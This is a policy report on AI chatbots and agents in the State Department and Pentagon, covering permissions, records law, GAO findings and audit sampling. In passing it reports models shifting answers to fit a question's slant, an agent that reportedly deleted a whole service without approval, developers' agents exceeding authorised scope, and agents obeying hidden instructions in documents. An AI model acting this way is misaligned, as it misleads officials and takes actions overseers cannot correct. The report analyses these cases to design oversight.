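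The wording of a question can sway a model's answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on data with known right answers. The models most likely to reach the correct conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most likely to abandon it when the wording pushed them in one direction. A department that buys whichever model scores best may therefore get one that tells each office what it seems to want. If the minister is known to favour a theory, several offices will probably phrase their questions around it, and the answers will appear to confirm it.

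The Army has started using generative AI to write doctrine, the official guidance on how its forces fight. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes doctrine writers using it to publish faster. They have more time to review than a desk officer, and their readers can report mistakes. But soldiers learn from doctrine, so a slant in one manual could shape how thousands of them see a problem, including those who later review the model's work.

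Giving some offices a different model would help a little. Stating in each assessment whether a model proposed the main explanation or only edited the wording would help more, because readers could then tell how many independent opinions they have. For the few questions that could lead to war or an evacuation, at least one team should work from the original reports and write its answer before any member consults the model.

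## Giving AI agents permission to act

Human review only works if someone can reject a model's output before it has an effect, and an agent may act before anyone has the chance. If StateChat gets a date wrong in a summary, an officer can still correct it before her meeting. But if an agent uses the same wrong date to book a family's flights and end the lease on their house, nobody may notice the mistake until after it has done both.

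Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) describes a commercial example that the Financial Times first reported. Kiro, an Amazon Web Services agent working on a software upgrade, purportedly deleted the whole service and started again. It could do this without anyone's approval, and the outage lasted 13 hours. If Kiro had only been able to suggest the deletion in a chat window, an engineer could have rejected it in seconds.

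The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps in a task. Suppose that moving a diplomat to a new post takes 30 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of a move with no mistakes is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so roughly one move in four will have at least one mistake. The employee who asked for the move may have to answer for all 30 steps, although she saw only her request and the result.

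### State starts with leave and relocation

Kelly Fletcher, the State Department's chief information officer, said in September 2025 that she wanted "AI agents that will take actions for humans", according to Defense One's *State Department CIO hopes agentic AI can help employees* (2025). For annual leave, for example, she wanted a tool that did more than tell her how many days she had left. The department's 2025 inventory of AI uses listed no agents.

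In April 2026 Amy Ritualo, the acting chief data and AI officer, said the department was still "at an exploration stage". In FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on 'high-volume workflows'* (2026), she suggested using agents for the moves that thousands of diplomats make every two or three years. A move can involve schools, pets and dozens of separate computer systems. The work suits an agent fairly well because it is repetitive and the diplomat has a strong reason to watch for mistakes. But some mistakes are much easier to fix than others: a form sent to the wrong office causes a day's delay, while a cancelled school place may go to another child. Beacon, the department's existing agent, already handles some relocation requests.

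Fletcher also plans to "slap AI agents on top of older systems to buy us some time", as she put it in FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to 'roll out agentic AI'*. The department would first repair the systems that cost most to maintain or are most likely to fail. This is a practical way to help staff who would otherwise wait years for new software. But an old system may offer only accounts with full access, so an agent that needs to change one field would also be able to change every other field.

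In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States advise organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, which may carry less risk than automating them with an agent. If staff want an agent because they have to enter the same leave dates in three systems, the department could instead abolish two of the entries.

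### Testing an agent on finished work

The department's most promising published trial uses an AI agent to sort through malware, software designed to damage or spy on a computer. Ray Romano, a deputy assistant director in its Cyber Threat and Investigations division, said an agent could sort through the malware on a thumb drive in 25 minutes, compared with four days for a person. If that means four eight-hour days, the agent would be about 77 times faster. According to FedScoop's *State Department is testing agentic AI to 'buy back time' for workers*, the agent runs in a sandbox, separate from live work, and Romano's team compares its results with analyses people have already completed.

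This is the right order, because the team can learn how the agent fails before anyone depends on it. Romano said he wanted to know both the time saved and the error rate, but he gave only the time. The error rate should also separate false alarms from missed infections, because a false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time, whereas a missed infection could let an attacker into the network. Some of the drives used for testing should be recent, because the model may have been trained on descriptions of older malware.

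The State Department says in its playbook that authorised experiments on its AI platform could use real departmental data from the start. That is reasonable for a tool that only reads data, such as a chatbot. A sandbox for testing an agent should also stop it from changing live records, because a failed experiment could otherwise alter someone's actual posting.

Ritualo ruled out letting the department's agents make foreign policy decisions, though they may help to stress-test policies. The rule is sound, but it does not cover agents that could influence those decisions indirectly, for example by choosing which reports an ambassador sees first.

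### Half a million assistants at the Pentagon

The Pentagon moved much faster. On 10 March 2026 it added Agent Designer, a Google tool, to GenAI.mil. Staff describe a task in ordinary language and the tool builds an assistant for it. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says these assistants can perform tasks with several steps, take in various sources of data and turn images containing controlled unclassified information into memos. It also says comptrollers, who manage budgets, can build apps to analyse financial data.

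Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, expected users to build a handful of agents. They built more than 40,000 in the first week and have deployed over half a million since, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. Google, which sells the tool, sponsored that page. The department's own figures are lower but older. An official counted 103,000 agents by mid-April, and Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that Stanley was still saying "more than 100,000" around the end of June.

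These totals are weak evidence of how many assistants can act in other systems. The official told Breaking Defense that some of the most popular ones draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. A person should review those drafts, so they carry much the same risks as any chatbot answer. Many assistants also get little use. The first 103,000 had recorded 1.1 million sessions, an average of about 11 each, where a session is one person using one agent once.

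Anyone can build an assistant, and the Pentagon has not described a separate approval for each one. The official said that the agents have an authority to operate at Impact Level 5, which shows "that it meets rigorous security controls". That approval covers the platform's security but not the accuracy of individual assistants, such as one that a clerk builds to calculate travel costs. Yet the department announced that staff could share their assistants with colleagues for "immediate deployment".

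Reviewing every assistant would be impractical. At 15 minutes each, half a million reviews would take 125,000 hours, the work of about 60 full-time staff for a year. The understaffed Responsible AI Division could not do this work, and the department is unlikely to fill its vacant posts, according to GAO findings reported by KJZZ. A better rule would exempt private drafting tools and require approval before an assistant can change a record, send a message or serve a whole office.

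Letting users build their own tools has benefits. MeriTalk reports that an agent Captain Hetrick's task force made for the White House's World Cup task force cut the time needed for a spot report, a short account of an incident, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. In an emergency, that speed could matter more than polished prose. But a false report would also reach people sooner, so someone who knows what happened should still read it before it goes out.

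Officials are more confident about moving fast than about measuring the results. Robert Malpass, a deputy AI chief, praised the team testing the safety and reliability of work that includes AI, and said he was "on team 'Go Fast'". Jacob Glassman said staff were "pressurized to use" the tools after the department lost many good people, but that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026). As with StateChat's reported savings, the gains will look larger than they are if nobody counts the time spent fixing mistakes.

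The Pentagon is also trying out agents on the paperwork for security approvals. Edwards quotes Stanley as saying that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks for which people now type "massive pages of documents". An agent could safely copy a server's settings into a form, but it should not be the only source for a statement that a security control works, because the authorising official relies on that statement when accepting the risk.

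### When developers' own agents went too far

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that AI developers' own agents had exceeded the scope their developers had authorised that year, and that OpenAI had paused some of its work as a result. These companies know their models better than any ministry does, so a ministry needs software outside the model to enforce an agent's limits and should not rely on written instructions.

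The incidents are much weaker evidence about an office agent that can only read one leave balance and submit one form. Even if it ignored its instructions, it would have access to little else. It is more likely to fail in mundane ways, such as entering the wrong week or obeying a hidden instruction in a document.

That reassurance holds only if the access is narrow. An assistant described as a tool for managing leave, but signed in with a personnel officer's account, can open whatever the officer can. CISA (2026) lists "privilege escalation", in which a system gains more access than anyone meant to give it, among the risks of agents. The office should check what the agent's account can do, and check again when the supplier changes the model, because a more capable model may find ways to use access that the old one did not use.

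### How to grant permission

An office can decide what an agent may do in seven steps:

1. List every action the agent's account makes possible, including those nobody intends it to take.
2. Sort the actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much harm a mistake would do.
3. Give the agent the least access that the task needs, preferably no more than the user has, and end it when the task ends.
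4. Require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo or could do serious harm, and withhold the ones that should always belong to a person.
5. Log every action, with the information the agent used and the name of anyone who approved it.
6. Name one person who answers for the agent.
7. Keep a way to stop it that does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

The fourth step is easy to overdo. Suppose the State Department handled 5,000 moves a year and the agent asked for approval at all 30 steps. Staff would face 150,000 requests, and automation bias would soon lead them to approve many without checking. If only three steps were hard to undo and the agent asked for approval only at those, staff would face 15,000 requests. With the 1% error rate from before and a reviewer who caught 80% of errors, the chance of an uncaught mistake at one of those three steps would fall from about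 3% to 0.6%. About 24% of moves would still have a mistake somewhere in the other 27 steps, but staff could correct those.

Naming one person as responsible for an AI agent's actions is harder than it seems. Ritualo wants employees to understand that an agent's actions and outcomes "are owned by them". This discourages people from blaming the machine and matches diplomatic custom. *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, notes that diplomats put their names on the cables they send, and that institutions must state who is responsible when AI-assisted analysis proves wrong.

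It is unfair to hold a user responsible for a setting she could neither see nor change. She should answer for what she asked the agent to do and for each action she approved. The agent's named owner should answer for its instructions, its access and any fault that affects several users. When the owner leaves for another post, the agent should stop until someone else accepts ownership. Similarly, the Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 holds developers fully accountable for any code AI writes and requires them to treat it as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk. It is unclear whether a clerk who creates an assistant by describing it in plain English counts as a developer.

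Stopping an agent safely also takes planning. Typing "stop" into the chat may not work, so an administrator should be able to disable the agent's account directly. But disabling it partway through a relocation could leave a family with a cancelled lease and no flights. The log should therefore show which steps are complete, so that a person can finish the rest or reverse what was done.

### An agent that drafts, clears and sends a cable

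Suppose an embassy officer has met a deputy transport minister about a port strike and wants an agent to help report it. Before an embassy sends a cable, the offices with an interest in the subject usually have to agree to the text, which is called clearing it, and an authorised official releases it. The office might set these permissions:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Permission |
|---|---|---|
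| Search earlier cables | Yes, though exposure of restricted text is permanent | Allowed, with the officer's own access rights |
| Write or correct a draft | Yes | Allowed, in her working folder only |
| Suggest who should clear it | Yes | Allowed, as a suggestion |
| Send the draft to those offices | Only partly, once they have read it | The officer approves the text and the list |
| Record an office's agreement | Only partly, if the cable has gone | A person in that office only |
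| Lower the security marking | No, if the text has spread | An authorised person only |
| Release the cable | No | An authorised official only |

The officer gives the agent her notes. It finds two earlier cables about the port and writes a draft, then points out that her notes and the draft give different dates for the next round of talks. She corrects the date. She also writes the paragraph on what the minister wanted, because she was in the room and heard how he answered. The NYU centre likewise argues that an agent can report what every delegation said but not what they meant.

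The agent then suggests that the economic and political sections clear the draft. The officer adds the labour attaché, who follows the unions. An office that never receives the draft can't object to it, so a bad list can change what the embassy tells Washington. The officer approves the list, and the agent sends the draft.

A person in each section has to clear the text. If both sections let their own agents reply, three models could settle the text of a cable that only its author had read. The agent also should not treat silence as agreement. Officials sometimes assume that colleagues who don't reply by a set deadline have no objection, but that would be much less safe if an agent were sending out dozens of drafts a day.

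The labour attaché changes "the union will accept" to "the union may accept" in a draft cable. The agent enters the change, shows it to everyone and sends it to the two sections that had already agreed, so they can confirm. The cable system can enforce this step by storing a digital fingerprint of the text with each approval. If anyone changes a word, the fingerprint no longer matches and the system blocks the cable. This check runs outside the model, so it works even if the model misinterprets its instructions.

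Finally, the deputy chief of mission reads the cable and releases it herself. The agent's account does not have permission to release it. If she spots a problem afterwards, the embassy can send a correction, but some readers may already have acted on the first version.

The embassy could loosen some of these permissions as it gathers evidence. For example, it might ask experienced officers to write their own clearance lists for old cables without seeing the agent's suggestions. If the agent included every necessary office in all of 299 cases, that would be evidence for an error rate below 1%, and the embassy could let it circulate routine drafts without asking. A person should still release each cable, because a final read takes a few minutes and a released cable can't be fully recalled.

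## Keeping records and auditing the system

An embassy can judge whether its agent deserves more freedom only if it has kept a record of what the agent did and what people corrected. An auditor needs the same record, usually a year or more later, when the officers involved have moved to other posts. In 2021 GAO wrote a framework to help outsiders verify government AI, built on four principles (governance, data, performance and monitoring), according to Homeland Security Today's *GAO Develops Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Federal Agencies*. For a chatbot, an auditor needs at least these records:

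| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Inventory of uses | Which offices rely on the tool, and for what |
| Prompts and outputs | What staff asked and what they received |
| Model version | Whether a fault belongs to the current model or an earlier one |
| Passages retrieved | Whether the search or the summary went wrong |
| Reviewer's changes | Whether anyone checked, and how many errors got past them |
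| Error reports | When the department learned of a fault, and how fast it acted |

The reviewer's changes are the hardest to keep, because an officer usually copies the answer into a document and edits it there. Nothing then links the original answer in the chatbot's log to the final version in the filing system. A department can link them cheaply by having the software attach the conversation's reference number to any text that staff export.

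### When a prompt is a federal record

The Federal Records Act covers information that an agency makes or receives while doing public business and keeps, or should keep, as evidence of what it did and decided. An agency may destroy records only on a schedule that the National Archives has approved.

The National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* covers inputs, outputs, data, audit trails and software. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that using an AI platform does not automatically create a federal record and that there is no "one size fits all" rule for what to preserve. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, adds that the retention rules do not apply when staff use AI for "personal convenience".

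If an officer asks StateChat to shorten her own email, the result is probably a convenience rather than a record. If she attaches a StateChat summary of a port strike to a memo for the ambassador, the summary is very likely a record. Under the Archives' older regulations, a draft generally counts as a record if staff circulated it for approval, comment or action and it helps explain a decision. But if she reads the summary alone and then briefs the ambassador aloud, she hasn't circulated it and could honestly regard it as a private aid, even though it may have shaped his decision as much as the memo would have.

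The exception is still sensible. Without it, StateChat's 67,000 prompts a week would add about 3.5 million records a year, most of them trivial. The risk is that users decide what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. It is safer to log everything automatically, separate the records from the rest, and delete the rest after a fixed period. Two years would give most internal auditors time to draw a sample.

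The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request agency records. It has no special category for prompts, so agencies have to apply tests that courts developed for paper. In 1984 the federal appeals court in Washington held that appointment calendars officials kept for their own convenience were not agency records, but that daily agendas they sent to staff were. By that reasoning, a private prompt seems less likely to be an agency record than a shared conversation.

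Even when a prompt is an agency record, the agency can often withhold it. FOIA exempts internal discussion that precedes a decision, and in 2021 the Supreme Court confirmed that this exemption can cover drafts that never went further. A prompt such as "List the arguments for closing our consulate" reveals what an official was considering, so the agency would probably refuse to release it. The agency would have a weaker case for withholding a plain summary of newspaper articles, because it generally has to release facts that it can separate from the discussion.

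These exemptions limit what the public sees, but they do not allow a department to withhold a log from Congress. A requester or an auditor can get a log only if it still exists. The Army considered records policy and FOIA requests when it blocked NIPRGPT in April 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

### What became of NIPRGPT's data?

When the Air Force closed NIPRGPT eight months later, its 700,000 users lost access to their chat histories and workspaces, as the Air Force had warned them in a memo that DefenseScoop obtained. Uploaded files would not move to GenAI.mil automatically. Users had three weeks to "export or reconstitute" any critical material stored only in NIPRGPT, but the Air Force provided no export tool, so they had to copy it out by hand.

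The Air Force said in the memo that official products such as memos and slides should already be in its repositories. Storing them there preserves the finished documents but not the evidence of how staff made them. Suppose an airman challenges a performance review that his supervisor drafted with NIPRGPT. The repository would contain the review, but it wouldn't show what the supervisor typed, which sentences the model invented or whether anyone corrected them.

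Chats described as "unavailable" may also still exist, since the Air Force could have archived them or left them on a contractor's servers instead of wiping them. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop in December that the department was still finalising its plan for the data, and that the plan would comply with two government security standards. Those standards cover matters such as how to protect stored data and wipe a disk, while records law determines which chats to preserve. ExecutiveGov confirms that the shutdown went ahead on 31 December, but there is no public account of what the Air Force did with the data.

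Keeping every NIPRGPT conversation would have been risky. Eighteen months of them would include personal details and sensitive combinations of facts, and each extra year of storage gives attackers more time to steal them. But the Air Force said that NIPRGPT usage data had informed the Pentagon's whole approach to generative AI. Anyone who wants to check that reasoning, or find out whether 80,000 or 700,000 people used AI before GenAI.mil, would need the logs. Keeping a random sample of conversations under restricted access would have preserved most of the logs' value with much less risk.

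An experiment needs a closing plan from the start, and that plan should also cover its logs. The plan should name the office that will take custody of the logs, state how long that office will keep them, and require the supplier to certify that it has deleted its own copies.

### GAO examines the Pentagon

A Senate committee asked GAO to look at how the Pentagon implements and oversees its responsible AI guidance. The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

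According to GAO, the CDAO writes guidance and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. CDAO officials said the Responsible AI Division was meant to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and to reduce policy barriers. Testing can speed up adoption when good results give commanders confidence in a tool, but it conflicts with that aim when results suggest that a launch should wait.

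The division's ten authorised posts date from a 2023 memo and include an AI ethicist. Three were filled in February 2026, which meant one person for every 126 of the department's 378 known AI uses. The division doesn't have to review each use itself, but it is supposed to help the people who do. The department had completed 35 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan in about four years, leaving 29 unfinished, but the tasks vary so much that the total is a poor measure of how dangerous the gaps are.

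The Responsible AI Working Council had been the department's permanent forum for such problems since May 2021. It did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025, and during that time four components had difficulties that they thought it could have helped with. Bot Mutiny reports that Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and that the Air Force struggled to get examples from others while building its own governance structure. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

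The office had to stop convening the council, its main forum, to write the generative AI toolkit, so it has too few people for either job. For someone concerned only with chatbots, the toolkit may have been more useful than a few council meetings.

Hegseth would probably not mind if the council missed a meeting. In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, he called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable. He has a point, since a slow committee can delay a useful tool without making it safer. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology took the opposing view, telling Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". On that view, troops need testing to show them what a system can and can't do so that they can use it quickly in a fight. The two views are compatible if the council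 meets briefly, settles specific questions and publishes the answers.

### Ten projects, ten answers

GAO surveyed the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies about one AI project each. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

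| Answer about the project | Components out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Took at least one step on governance | 10 |
| Set up an oversight body in guidance, or began to | 9 |
| Set up oversight activities in guidance, or began to | 7 |
| Outputs will be monitored continuously | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| Identified operational risks | 6 |
| Sharing resources and practices would help | 6 |
| No requirements matched the six tenets | 4 |

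Nine components had started setting up an oversight body, but only seven had started defining what it would do. When asked about risks, six teams said they had found some, which means they had at least looked. The four that found none may have had safe projects, or they may not have looked hard enough.

Some components also described practical obstacles. A Marine Corps respondent said the responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where some of the riskiest work takes place. An Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data or algorithms. The second complaint also applies to the commercial models on GenAI.mil.

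The rest of the survey is weak evidence about chatbots, since most of the projects described publicly are weapons or battlefield tools. Some were at an early stage, and the survey closed almost four months before GenAI.mil opened. GAO also says the results do not generalise. Even if it had chosen the ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share from about 7% to 65%.

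The findings about the central office are much more relevant, since the same understaffed division is responsible for guidance on every kind of AI. An assistant that a clerk builds in Agent Designer gets much less testing than the military gives a weapon before use, so it depends more on central guidance and training.

The Pentagon agreed by email with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's workforce needs. But officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the CDAO was restructuring. The department could meet the second recommendation without hiring by lending staff from elsewhere, but it has not said that it will. On 22 October GAO told NPR that neither change had been made. Eight days is too short a time to judge the Pentagon's response, though a charter is only a few pages long and should not take long to write.

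The restructuring followed a change in August 2025, when the CDAO stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and moved under the research and engineering office. Some analysts feared that this would sideline the CDAO. Andrew Mapes, its deputy head, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change lets it move "much more quickly". Both could be right, because the new arrangement may help the CDAO deliver tools but make it harder for its overseers to report problems to the department's leaders.

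### Who has to publish a list

Civilian agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. In these inventories, GAO counted 1,110 AI uses of all kinds at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. The Pentagon is exempt, and GAO left it out when checking whether the civilian inventories were complete and accurate.

An enemy could learn a lot from a public list of the Pentagon's targeting tools, so some secrecy is justified. That argument is hard to extend to office chatbots, which the department advertises in press releases. The Pentagon could publish a list of its unclassified administrative uses and give the rest of the list to congressional committees. Even its internal list is incomplete. GAO reported in 2022 that it left out classified work, and CDAO officials said in 2026 that the real number of uses was probably higher than 378.

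The total also depends on what counts as a use. A month after officials gave GAO that figure, the Pentagon opened Agent Designer, and staff have since built more than half a million assistants. Listing them all would be impractical, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from a single entry reading "GenAI.mil". A workable inventory would have one entry for each purpose that affects people outside the office that built the tool.

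The State Department must publish an annual inventory of its AI uses, but the list can quickly become outdated. The 2025 edition listed no agents, but an agent called Beacon now handles personnel and relocation requests. The inventory presumably also omits the generative AI on the department's classified network, because M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. An auditor could start by comparing the inventory with the 120 projects that staff have built on StateChat's platform.

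### Can the auditors get in?

The DoD Inspector General examined how the CDAO governs and buys AI in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024). The evaluation came out 13 months before GenAI.mil opened. It covered strategy, policy and acquisition, so it doesn't show how often the Pentagon's chatbots are wrong. An audit of StateChat or GenAI.mil would have to begin with the logs.

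Inspectors general can demand documents, but their independence is limited. The defence secretary can stop an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence, although Congress must be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including those for the Pentagon and the State Department.

GAO is more independent, but it relies on departments to hand over documents. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) recommended that the Pentagon and GAO agree on a procedure for requests about highly sensitive information. Pentagon management accepted the recommendation, but it was still open when the audit came out.

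GAO reviewed the access that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had to data at six other agencies. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agencies withheld records and that two challenged GAO's authority to investigate at all. Without those records, GAO could not establish how much access DOGE had or whether it followed security rules. An auditor would need the same kind of record to find out which staff and contractors had read StateChat's logs, although the DOGE case did not involve chatbots.

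### What Congress has done so far

On 21 September 2026 three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in a letter that agencies had put AI adoption and "experimentation" ahead of "effective governance". They cited "recent events". Military Times treats the letter as a warning about the Pentagon's AI push. GAO's findings three weeks later gave the senators better evidence, but as members of the minority they could not compel anyone to answer their questions.

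Members of both parties have raised this concern. At a hearing in May 2025, the Republican congressman Don Bacon said the Pentagon often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

In October GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out two older recommendations. One is to define which organisations are responsible for working together on AI, and the other is to assign responsibility for identifying the department's AI workforce, with a deadline. According to GAO, the Pentagon had planned to assign job codes to AI staff by September 2026 but said it needed more money, and by September 2025 it had sent no update. An order in the annual defence act would carry more weight than a third recommendation because the department could not waive it. Reed has also called for Congress to provide "rules of the road" for military AI.

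Congress could strengthen its oversight by asking for better data. GAO's audit took 25 months, and GenAI.mil opened and gained 1.7 million users before the audit ended. A short quarterly report on the number of outputs checked, serious errors found and tools withdrawn would reach committees while they could still act on it.

### How allies audit secret systems

Most allied countries split oversight between a general auditor and a separate body for intelligence. This division works badly for language models because the same product can write consular letters on one network and summarise intelligence on another.

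Britain's National Audit Office has a legal right to see the documents of the Foreign Office and the defence ministry, and it reports to Parliament. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects how the intelligence agencies and armed forces use surveillance powers. If staff fed intercepted messages to a chatbot, the commissioner might examine how they got the messages and the audit office might examine what the chatbot cost, but neither would necessarily check whether the chatbot's summaries were right.

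Canada has gone furthest towards closing the gap in oversight between departments. Its National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can examine national security or intelligence work in any federal department, so it could trace a summary from the foreign ministry to the defence department. It can see classified material, but not cabinet confidences. The Auditor General remains responsible for reviewing ordinary office use.

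Australia's Auditor-General can demand papers from defence officials, but the Attorney-General can keep sensitive findings out of the public version of an audit. In 2018 the government used this power on an audit of the Hawkei armoured vehicle. An inspector-general with strong powers to compel evidence oversees the intelligence agencies.

In the Netherlands, the Court of Audit examines the ministries, while a review committee called the CTIVD oversees the civilian and military intelligence services. The CTIVD can search those services' systems directly. Other countries should let auditors search government chatbot systems in the same way, because if auditors have to ask a department for examples, the department chooses what they see.

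### An audit of 100 answers

An auditor with access to the log can estimate the error rate herself. She picks a period, lists every answer in it and draws 100 at random. Experts who did not build the tool compare each answer with its sources, using a definition of "serious error" that they wrote beforehand.

Suppose auditors find six serious errors in a sample of 100 answers. The best estimate of the serious error rate is 6%, but another 100 answers could easily have contained four errors or nine. The 95% range is roughly 3% to 12%. For a system that handles 67,000 prompts a week, that is about 2,000 to 8,000 serious errors a week.

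That range is wide, but it is narrow enough for some decisions. If the department approved the tool because tests supported an error rate below 1%, the approval no longer holds, because with a true rate of 1% the chance of six or more errors in 100 answers is less than one in a thousand. The sample is much less useful for spotting small changes. A drop from six errors to three in the next audit could easily be luck.

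| Sample | Errors found | 95% range | Grading time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | about 3% to 12% | 25 hours |
| 400 | 24 | about 4% to 9% | 100 hours |

An audit's accuracy depends far more on the size of the sample than on the size of the log, so a large department does not need to grade more answers than a small one. It does need separate samples for its most sensitive work, because a hundred answers drawn from everything StateChat writes might include dozens of routine emails and no reports on human rights.

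If the department has kept its reviewers' changes, the auditor can then check what happened to the six errors. If reviewers corrected four and the other two reached a final document, two out of 100 gives a range of about 0.6% to 7% for the rate of uncorrected errors. This rate matters most to the people who read the documents.

If an auditor samples 100 answers and the department cannot produce ten of them, she should report ten missing and not replace them with others. The missing answers might be harmless, or somebody might have had a reason to delete them. Sampling only answers that users complained about would also distort the result, because users complain about errors they have noticed.

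### Signs that oversight exists only on paper

- The oversight committee has no charter, no minutes and no date for its next meeting.
- Progress reports give the number of users and hours saved, but no errors.
- Thousands of people use the tool and nobody has reported a fault for months.
- Reviewers approve long drafts within seconds and almost never change them.
- The test results on file are for a model that the department has since replaced.
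- The log holds the answers but not the sources or the model version.
- The named owner of a tool has moved to another post.
- Auditors receive a summary written by the team they are auditing.
- The department has accepted a recommendation but given it no budget, deadline or person in charge.

Any of these can have an innocent explanation. A lack of error reports may only mean that the feedback button is hard to find, and a very short approval may be fine if a colleague spent the morning checking the draft. An auditor can test such explanations by asking for one case in the past year where a check changed the outcome, such as a delayed launch, a withdrawn assistant or a rejected draft. In a department with tens of thousands of users, somebody should be able to name one and produce the record.
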